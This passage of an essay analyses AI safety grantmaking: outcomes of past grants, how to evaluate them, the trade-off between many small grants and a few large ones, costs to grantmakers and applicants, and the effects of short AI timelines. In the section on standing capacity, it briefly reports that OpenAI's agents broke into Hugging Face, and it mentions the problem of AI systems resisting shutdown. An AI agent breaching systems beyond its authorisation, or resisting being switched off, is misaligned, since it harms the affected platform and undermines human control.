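MATS received $316,000 from the fund in June 2022, when it was an eight-week programme with seven mentors. Leap Laboratories received $195,000 for its first year of research into interpreting any kind of AI model. Palisade Research, which planned to show the public and governments what AI systems could do in cyberattacks, was to get $98,000 for six months. These three seed grants average about $200,000, nearly five times the fund's usual grant. The fund's record is therefore better evidence for mid-sized first grants to organisations than for very small ones.

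The fund had doubts about some of these grants. It gave $200,000 to three people to spend four months building Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction website. Zhang recommended the grant mainly as a bet on the founders, and was pleased a year later with how fast they worked. In June 2023 Zhang was less sure of the grant's value, partly because money for such projects had become much scarcer.

Manifund describes two smaller grants in its 2026 appeal for donations. It gave Neuronpedia its first $2,500, and Neuronpedia's interpretability tools are now used at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also paid Robert Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. A year later, Long founded the nonprofit Eleos AI, which has since raised over $2 million.

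Several funders can claim the same success. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2023 and $25,000 from Manifund that July. Bloom later built widely used software for studying sparse autoencoders and now leads work on model transparency at UK AISI. The Long-Term Future Fund had also approved $10,840 for a workshop that Long ran, six months before Manifund's grant. Adding up the funders' lists of successes would count both people twice.

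Manifund's strongest case is the $143,000 that went to Timaeus, a forerunner of Resolution. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* values that money as though Timaeus were a start-up with shareholders. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised from all its donors in 2023. By this calculation the $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

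The conclusion depends heavily on giving Timaeus 20 per cent of the credit. Manifund considers this conservative, because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and a 50 per cent share would make the grant worth about $19 million. But if Timaeus deserves less than about 14 per cent of the credit, the grant's value no longer covers the budget. Even at 20 per cent, it falls just short if Manifund counts only the $108 million that Resolution is sure to receive.

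A bigger difficulty is that the calculation measures money raised, not research done. Coefficient Giving's grant shows that it has confidence in Resolution's founders, but it is still unknown whether they will solve any alignment problems.

### Grants that led nowhere

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games to make a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, *Review of past grants* (2024) found no trace of the game. The company's only release was an older city-building game that it had since abandoned.

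The manager who had evaluated the application replied that the grant looked bad in retrospect and that they probably wouldn't make it again. They added that the fund had made it when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find, and that most early-stage ventures produce nothing. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, believed the company had worked the hours it promised. The fund had not paid in stages. Parikh thought staged payments might have helped, but that agreeing on what should trigger each one could easily double the time it takes to evaluate an application.

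The review describes many other grants as equally bad or worse, including grants to digital creators who made almost nothing and independent researchers who had published no papers. It doesn't name or count these grants, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it. Some of the researchers without papers may have published posts instead.

Failures are harder to study than successes, however common they are, because many assessments and progress reports are not public. Sempere kept most of the 23 assessments private, since a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk, and the reviewer might be wrong. *Review of past grants* picked a company for the same reason. The fund received progress reports from recipients every six months but did not publish them. Parikh said in 2024 that EA Funds had commissioned an evaluation of past grants and was unhappy with the results. EA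 Funds does not seem to have published the evaluation.

Other programmes have tried to report on every recipient. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* lists the blog's grants with updates in the recipients' own words, one year after the second round of awards and three years after the first. These grants cover far more than AI. Many recipients had not replied, and those with nothing to show were probably the least likely to do so. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), by Jesse Richardson of Manifund, also covers both good and bad choices and describes some grants as poor fits. Such reports are more useful to a donor than a list of successes, but they can't show what would have happened to the recipients without the money.

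### A comparison near the funding bar

The Long-Term Future Fund's own files could be used to assess what small grants have produced better than any list of cases. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023.

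Managers scored precisely only when an application was close to the threshold, so the scores are nearly useless for testing whether the highest-rated people did best. In 2021, four of the six managers gave the maximum score to a $35,000 grant for John Wentworth's research, but a year's worth of top scores would mix real enthusiasm with quick approvals. The scores are better suited to a regression discontinuity, which needs precision only near the threshold. An analyst could compare people who scored 2.4 with people who scored 2.6 in early 2023, and see how many in each group were still working on AI safety two or three years later.

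The method would have to account for how the managers made decisions. They knew the score needed for funding, so the usual check for a cluster of scores just above it would be essential. The fund also tended to approve a grant if one manager was very keen and the rest were neutral, so some exceptions to the cutoff are likely. By 2023 a single manager read most applications, with the chair checking, so many average scores were one person's opinion.

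The changes in the funding bar allow another comparison. Applicants who scored between 2.0 and 2.5 received grants only before November 2022, while those who scored above 2.5 received them both before and after. Suppose that 60 per cent of the lower group and 70 per cent of the higher group from the first period stayed in the field, compared with 45 and 68 per cent from the second. The gap would have grown from 10 points to 23, which would suggest that a grant raised the chance of staying by about 13 points. Comparing the gaps removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the loss of FTX's money or the boom in AI jobs after late 2022.

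This only works if a score of 2.3 meant the same thing in both periods. It may not have, because managers used the scores mainly to estimate whether an application would clear the bar, and the bar had moved.

The grants on hold could be used to study the effects of delay, by comparing applicants who got their money late, or never, with those who scored slightly higher and got it at once. The applicants on hold had passed the fund's test, and the fund expected to pay several of them after it had raised more money. In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published disguised examples of the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of money. NIH laboratories that waited for renewals lost staff, but nobody knows whether independent researchers also give up when funding is delayed.

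Each of these comparisons would be small. About 160 of the 261 listed grants date from before the bar rose in November 2022, and 28 per cent of those is around 45. With about 50 people in each group, an analyst would have a good chance of detecting only differences of at least 26 percentage points, such as 50 per cent against 76. That is twice the effect that narrowly missing an NIH grant had on scientists' chances of leaving. The holds probably affected 7 to 13 grants per month, judging by the number of applications and the fund's acceptance rates. An analyst could get larger samples by combining the fund's records with those of other funders, as Traag and colleagues did with six agencies.

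Nobody appears to have published any of these comparisons. The public database lists only successful applicants, and so does Trace, which *Announcing Trace* describes as holding more than 4,500 AI safety grants worth $2.8 billion. Trace would be a quick way to find out which recipients of small grants later raised larger ones, but the names and scores of rejected applicants are in the fund's own files. An evaluator would need permission to use those records, and should judge what each person went on to do without knowing who had received a grant.

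None of this would show whether a larger or longer grant does more than a smaller or shorter one. The fund's files might help there too, since Bergal and colleagues say that managers sometimes differed on how much to pay the same person. If some managers were consistently more generous, and the chair assigned applications without regard to subject or quality, an analyst could compare people who got a generous manager with those who got a strict one. But if the chair sent theorists to one manager and engineers to another, the comparison would mostly reflect differences between theorists and engineers.

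## Many small grants or a few large ones

Without such comparisons, funders who prefer many small grants rely on four premises: a few grants produce most of the value, nobody can tell in advance which ones they will be, a small grant is enough to show whether a person or an idea is promising, and each extra grant costs little to make. If all of this is true, a funder should back as many people as it can, then give more money to the few who do well. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, where some managers of the Long-Term Future Fund plan to go on making grants, thinks in roughly these terms. *Our grantmaking process* compares the ARM Fund to a venture capital firm that backs many start-ups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed.

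The case for small grants depends on how fast the chance of success rises with grant size and on how well funders choose. Heavy-tailed payoffs alone don't favour small grants. Twenty-five grants with a 2 per cent chance each of a major result produce half a major result on average, and so do four grants with a 12.5 per cent chance each. If a funder could identify successful projects in advance, heavy tails would be a strong reason to give those projects nearly all its money.

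### An example with $1 million

Suppose a funder has $1 million. It could make twenty-five grants of $40,000, each with a 2 per cent chance of a major result, or four grants of $250,000, each with an 8 per cent chance. The chance of at least one major result is one minus the chance that every grant misses:

twenty-five small grants: 1 − 0.98^25 = 40 per cent

four large grants: 1 − 0.92^4 = 28 per cent

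Each large grant would need about a 12 per cent chance of success for the large grants to match the small ones. A $250,000 grant is 6.25 times as big as a $40,000 one, so it would have to be almost six times as likely to succeed. The example assumes an elasticity of 0.76 in the scaling model, and the large grants would match the small ones at about 0.97. If the elasticity were 0.33, as Mairesse and colleagues found for papers, each large grant would have a 3.7 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one of the four succeeded would be only 14 per cent.

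Fixed costs can reverse this. If getting started uses up $20,000 of every grant, a small grant leaves $20,000 for research and a large one leaves $230,000, 11.5 times as much. If the small grant's chance stays at 2 per cent and the elasticity at 0.76, each large grant has a 12.7 per cent chance. Together, the four large grants have a 42 per cent chance, slightly higher than the small grants.

The example also treats the grants as independent. Suppose instead that all of them depend on the same approach to alignment, which has an even chance of being good. If it is good, each small grant has a 4 per cent chance and each large one 16 per cent, so the average chances are the same as before. The chance of at least one major result falls to 32 per cent for the small grants and 25 per cent for the large ones. Much of the benefit of making many grants comes from backing different ideas, so a funder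 that backs twenty-five people with the same idea benefits less.

### When the next applicant is weaker

A funder that makes twenty-five grants has to fund lower-ranked applicants than one that makes four. In the table, each applicant's chance of a major result is a fixed proportion lower than that of the applicant ranked just above. The top applicant has a 2 per cent chance with a small grant and an 8 per cent chance with a large one.

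| Fall in chance per place | Twenty-five grants of $40,000 | Four grants of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 28% |
| 2% | 33% | 28% |
| 5% | 25% | 27% |
| 10% | 17% | 25% |

If each applicant's chance of success is 5 per cent lower than that of the applicant ranked one place above, that is enough to remove the advantage of small grants. The twenty-fifth applicant then has a 0.6 per cent chance, less than a third of the best applicant's.

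People who make safety grants disagree about how fast quality falls as they fund more proposals. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) writes that in two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, he regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals rejected or left waiting too long because the team had too few people to evaluate them. But Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at the same funder, wrote before its 2025 call for proposals that staff had looked for opportunities they were missing and were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. Both accounts may be right, since governance and technical research draw on different people, and the 2025 call may have brought in better technical proposals.

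The order in which funders see proposals also matters. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers charity, warns that some proposals are still available only because other funders had good reasons to reject them. The quality of proposals may therefore fall more steeply for a small fund choosing from what Coefficient Giving has left unfunded than for Coefficient Giving itself.

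### Whether funders can pick winners

The table assumes that the funder ranks applicants correctly. If the ranking is random, the twenty-five people who receive small grants are no weaker on average than the four who receive large ones, and small grants keep their full advantage. The case for large grants therefore grows stronger as the funder's judgement improves.

The evidence favours the sceptics, since neither venture capitalists' early ratings nor MATS reviewers' scores predicted later results well. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* argues that very few reliable signs separate good grants from bad ones, and that applicants can fake most of them. It also claims, without evidence, that many of the most effective grants are small.

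Hazell quotes Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, as saying that many of the funder's most important recipients did not look important at first. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The project became MATS, which had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff for its first cohort.

The story supports the view that funders can't foresee the biggest successes, but it doesn't show how small a grant should be. The first grant to MATS was as big as the large grants in the example. Timaeus started with $143,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund's three seed grants to organisations averaged about $200,000. Neuronpedia's $2,500 is an exception, but most of the successes that safety funders describe in detail began with between $100,000 and $320,000, enough to pay more than one person or to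 last more than a few months.

Funders also choose which stories to tell. Nobody has published a list of every small, unpromising project that Coefficient Giving backed in 2019, so Berger's examples can't show what share of such projects succeeded. Hazell admits that many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to describe and recommends that readers ask grantmakers for more.

Ranking applicants roughly is easier than foreseeing which will be exceptional. Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed were much more successful, so a funder can probably rank the weakest applications last. Actual quality would then fall only slightly among the top-ranked applicants, whom the funder can't tell apart, and steeply near the bottom. That would favour spreading the money widely among credible applicants and not funding the rest.

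### What a small grant can show

A small first grant is most useful if the funder can use its results to decide whom to back next. But MATS, which began with five fellows and no staff, would have given a reviewer little sign of what it later became. A funder that judged it strictly after one cohort might have stopped supporting it. Six months of results can also mislead a funder about slow work, such as theory.

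Some American science funding now uses a version of this method. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the Moonshots programme of the Laude Institute, launched by a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity. The US National Science Foundation has added $17.25 million. A committee gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to develop their projects. The teams then compete for a $10 million round that lasts several years. The programme also includes a demo day.

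Bak-Coleman objects that this approach runs science like a start-up accelerator and that the list of topics favours what industry wants. The eight first grants cost $2 million, a fifth as much as the round they lead to, which is a modest price if they yield good information. But a demo day mainly tests whether a team can show something working after six months, and a proof that a popular method of overseeing AI can't work would be hard to demonstrate there.

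The smallest grants can't test ideas that need a lot of money to begin. If a project requires a $100,000 training run, a $40,000 grant has no chance of producing a major result, and neither do twenty-five separate grants of that size. Small grants are better for testing people than expensive ideas, because a person can show care and good judgement on a cheap problem.

### What each extra grant costs

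Evaluators' time is a small expense in money terms. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023. If five managers had each worked six hours a week for fifty weeks, they would have had 1,500 hours, or a little under six hours per grant. At $100 an hour, that comes to less than $600 per grant, or about 1.4 per cent of a $40,000 grant.

Spending the same hours on a grant seems to displace much more funding at a funder that has plenty of money and few staff. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, made that case in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post that was also a job advertisement. He wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Hazell guesses that a third of his time went on other work, such as advising recipients and writing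 strategy memos. At that rate, a 2,000-hour year leaves about 1,330 hours for grants. If a grantmaker moving $30 million a year divided those hours in proportion to grant size, a $40,000 grant would get less than two hours and a $250,000 grant about eleven.

If small grants take six hours each, the same grantmaker could make about 220 of them in a year, worth roughly $9 million. Coefficient Giving would give up more than $20 million of other grants for each grantmaker it assigned to this work. Small grants make more sense at a fund like the Transformative AI Fund, which would spend its $1 million long before it ran out of staff time.

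Legal work adds a cost that hardly depends on grant size. Open Philanthropy required legal checks before paying any award. In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Caleb Parikh explains that grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics took disproportionate time and created disproportionate legal risk for the charity that housed the fund, which gradually changed which grants he was willing to consider. A legal check costing $2,000 would use 5 per cent of a $40,000 grant but under 1 per cent of a $250,000 one, and individuals, who need these checks most, tend to receive smaller grants.

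Lightcone Commons charges donors a 5 per cent fee, of which 2 percentage points go to the evaluators. An evaluator earns $800 for recommending a $40,000 grant and $5,000 for a $250,000 one, though the smaller grant may take just as long to assess. The flat rate lets large grants subsidise the platform's work on small ones, but it also gives evaluators a reason to spend their time on the large ones.

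### Applicants' time

Every unsuccessful application takes time that somebody could have spent on research. Bak-Coleman imagines a one-year fellowship that draws 300 applicants who each spend a day applying. Together they use more working days than the fellowship pays for.

Applying for small safety grants has usually taken up a smaller share of the funded time than this. A six-month stipend covers about 125 working days. When the Long-Term Future Fund was accepting 19 per cent of applications, about five people applied for each grant, and if each spent a day applying, they used up 4 per cent of the time the grant paid for. At an acceptance rate of one in fifty and two days per application, the share would be 80 per cent. A funder that advertises widely and makes tiny grants could therefore use up almost as much of the field's research time as it funds.

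Grant application forms vary a great deal. Austin Chen of Manifund, who has applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund several times on behalf of projects, calls its application the most complicated he has ever seen. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the fund's allocation process and now runs Lightcone Commons, complains that applicants have to enter answers in several places and can lose the grant by forgetting one. Both also like some things about the fund, and Chen particularly likes that recipients can spend the money as they choose.

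Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped set up in April 2020 to fund Covid-19 research, is the best-known example of a grant process with short applications and quick decisions. It served scientists who already led university laboratories, so other people had vetted most of its applicants years before. A fund for newcomers to alignment can copy the short application but has to do more of the vetting itself.

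Lightcone Commons' current process is close to that model. Its *Apply for funding* says that applying takes a few minutes. The form asks what applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and some practical details, and they can edit their answers after submitting. Large grants can use short forms too. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a $10 million call in which most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the foundation expects a first application to take under an hour. It aims to reply within four weeks and decide within eight. The burden on applicants therefore depends mostly on how a funder designs its process, and is only a weak argument against small grants.

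Funders can also save time by letting one person decide. Manifund gives this as a reason for its regranting scheme, which needs no committee meetings. One commenter on Manifund's announcement called the Long-Term Future Fund's system of averaging several managers' scores overkill for many small grants. Twenty-two regrantors have made Manifund's 331 grants, an average of about fifteen each.

Quick decisions by one person allow more mistakes. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) worries that safety funding has returned to the freewheeling habits of 2022, when the FTX Future Fund gave many people budgets to distribute. Young asked readers which of those grants did the most harm. The usual argument for small grants doesn't account for such harm. If a few grants can do enormous good, a few might also do serious damage, and making more grants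 with less scrutiny raises the chance of both. Large grants can also do harm, and one commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looks fairly terrible in hindsight.

### Colleagues, advice and standing capacity

A small grant to one person rarely comes with colleagues. Foresight Institute tries to make up for this by offering office space and computing power alongside its grants, and applicants can ask for any combination of the three. This requires a building and a group of recipients in the same city, so a fund that supports people all over the world can't easily do the same.

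Recipients also benefit from the grantmaker's attention. 80,000 Hours reports that grantmakers have found board members, staff and co-founders for the people they fund, and have arranged coaching and media training. Spending an hour a month on each recipient takes 48 hours a year with four large grants and 300 hours with twenty-five small ones. Recipients of small grants usually need the help more, because they have no managers or experienced colleagues to ask.

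Large grants can pay for people who are available when something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) connects that role to Redwood's support from Coefficient Giving. A researcher halfway through a six-month project on a stipend would have found it hard to leave it and do the same job. An average count of major results would not capture this benefit, since an organisation may spend years preparing for an investigation that never comes.

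### Where the funders stand

EA Funds bases the Transformative AI Fund on the view that organisations are scarcer than money. It points out that alignment has many courses and fellowships that train individuals but much less support for people who want to start something. Most of these people would have to give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising, so a quick and reliable first grant could persuade more of them to try.

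If EA Funds is right, small grants reach further down the list of applicants and also lengthen it, so the twenty-fifth applicant may be someone who would otherwise never have applied. EA Funds offers no measurements, but something similar happened when rented computing made software companies cheaper to start and investors began backing less experienced founders. Chen also thinks that when money is abundant, the scarce resources are organisations, projects, people and good ideas, and advises young people to start projects instead of more schemes to help others start them.

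Parikh accepts that small grants need dedicated staff to work through them, but he doesn't think evaluators' hours are the largest constraint on distributing billions of dollars. He cares more about whether people notice and act on important considerations that others have underrated. He worries that full-time grantmakers lose touch with research and with what it takes to build an organisation. For this reason the Long-Term Future Fund relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded. Habryka goes further and doesn't believe grantmaking benefits from being a profession at all.

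Coefficient Giving's grantmakers think far too few people do their job. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. Muehlhauser's team has moved effort from open calls to creating new recipients. Its staff identify a gap, find a founder and help the founder start quickly and ambitiously. The team closed its call for AI governance proposals to make room for this, although finding founders takes more staff time per dollar than answering applications. It is giving up many small grants proposed by applicants for fewer, larger ones that it designs itself.

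That choice depends on what the team thinks the field needs. EA Funds argues instead that an open call brings in projects no funder would have thought to request. A funder that designs its own projects repeats its own blind spots, while one that waits for applications may not receive a proposal for the work it most wants.

Several people doubted the claim about capacity. Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated from older estimates that there were about 1,400 full-time workers in the field and about 50 grantmakers. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than 28 workers. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it is more useful to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work on safety if they had funding. Abramovitch was not convinced, and suggested that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, some grantmakers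 should run projects themselves.

The blogger Scott Alexander noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. He said he could name five that could use an extra $10 million, and wondered why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to fund them. Muehlhauser answered that such organisations may want a wider range of donors or fall below his team's standard for additional money. He said others had only recently become able to spend more, or were waiting to be evaluated.

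Two of those reasons are shortages of staff time, which a funder could ease by investigating less, as a commenter called Buhl suggested. Hazell replied in June that safety funders as a whole already demand less rigorous investigations than they did a year earlier. If extra scrutiny does little to help a funder pick successful grants, this change is sensible, and it reduces the staff time needed for both small grants and quick large ones.

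In Lightcone Commons, grant sizes depend on evaluators' judgements. Each evaluator compares the value of giving the next dollar to each project, so one organisation's first $10,000 can rank above another's second $100,000, and large and small grants compete for the same money. Donors see the rankings, decide which evaluators to follow and can check where an additional $1 million would go before they commit it. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, much of it from donors who also support other safety funds.

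### More money than applicants

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Its best guess is that the total from all years was still under $5 billion in mid-2026. The writer Nan Ransohoff estimates that staff at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes once both companies have gone public. Stan reports that Berger projects about $40 billion. If one-twentieth of Ransohoff's range went to AI safety, that would be $1.9 billion to $5 billion a year.

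These sums depend on donors keeping their promises. *Reflections on "third wave" philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* points out that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth, but nobody knows whether they and their employees will honour such pledges. Some of the money may also go into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities later. Fortune (2026) reports that Americans already hold more than $300 billion in these accounts, which pay out only about a quarter of their assets each year. If new donors paid out at that rate, 44 per cent of a gift would have left the account after two years.

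Even so, small grants could not absorb much of this money. Coefficient Giving expects to spend about $1 billion on AI in 2026. At $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 grants, or about eighteen for every full-time worker in Abramovitch's estimate. The magazine Asterisk similarly expects philanthropic money in general to arrive faster than anyone can use it.

The example shows why extra money tends to go into larger grants. Suppose the funder has already made its twenty-five small grants, and quality falls by 5 per cent with each place in the ranking. With another $840,000, it could fund the next 21 applicants, adding about 0.07 major results on average, or raise the best four people's grants from $40,000 to $250,000 each, adding about 0.22. The funder should raise the four grants unless small grants attract new applicants as good as the ones it already has.

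For the same reason, a small fund is still useful in a richer field. Each large grant needs a recipient with a track record, and someone has to fund recipients before they have one. Since that first stage costs little, a funder could double its spending on it without noticeably reducing its large grants. It might run out of staff, though, since one grantmaker gives out only about $9 million a year this way.

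### If very capable AI arrives soon

Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that many employees of the leading AI companies expect AI to take over AI research completely within a year or two. Alignment work finished after that may have little effect, or AI systems may be able to do it faster. The table gives the chance that a project delivers its result before AI progress overtakes it, assuming the risk of being overtaken is the same each year.

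| Time until the result | 5% risk a year | 30% risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 97% | 84% |
| 1 year | 95% | 70% |
| 2 years | 90% | 49% |
| 5 years | 77% | 17% |

At a 5 per cent annual risk, a five-year project has to be worth about 1.3 times as much as a six-month one to be equally attractive. At 30 per cent, it has to be worth five times as much, so the funder should prefer work that produces results early and fund long theoretical projects only if success would be very valuable.

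Short horizons also weaken the case for small first grants, because the funder has less time to use what it learns. If each grant lasts six months and the renewal decision takes two more, a funder can run fifteen cycles in ten years but only three in two years. According to Lightcone Commons, the wait for a charitable grant is usually more than six months, which would use up over a quarter of the two years before any work began. Habryka plans to hold funding rounds every three months and to shorten them to about a month as AI progress speeds up.

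A funder with a two-year horizon therefore has reason to fund several uncertain projects at once and to give promising recipients large sums quickly. EA Funds cites Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will matter most for whether the field grows in time. It also cites a precedent outside AI, Coefficient Giving's decision to raise its 2026 support for the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly to prepare projects for future donors.

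Short AI timelines are a reason not to commit to a project for long, but they aren't a reason to deny a researcher a secure income. A funder can promise someone two years of pay and let them change topics as the field changes. If AI progress made their work useless after a year, an agreed notice period would limit the loss to a few months' pay. The researcher could still plan to stay, and the funder would avoid two or three rounds of renewal during a busy period.

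Funders also have to consider that AI companies might do badly. The first question in Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. Chen wrote the list in October 2026 and published it in late November with comments from about five people. One commenter, who would have guessed higher, reported that the AI model Claude put the chance at 10 per cent. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who pay for much of the field, also have much of their wealth in AI. Anthropic had gone public by the time he published the list, so some of the expected money is now easier to give away, but its value still depends on the share price.

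Another commenter wondered whether a crash would matter much, since safety funding would be worth less if AI stalled. It would be worth less in the short run, but long projects would have time to finish. Researchers on six-month grants would lose their income just as their slower ideas became worth pursuing. A funder can insure against this by selling some of its AI shares now and reserving a second year of pay for the researchers it most wants to keep. For ten people at $80,000 a year, that reserve would be $800,000, which the funder could spend on something else if no crash came.
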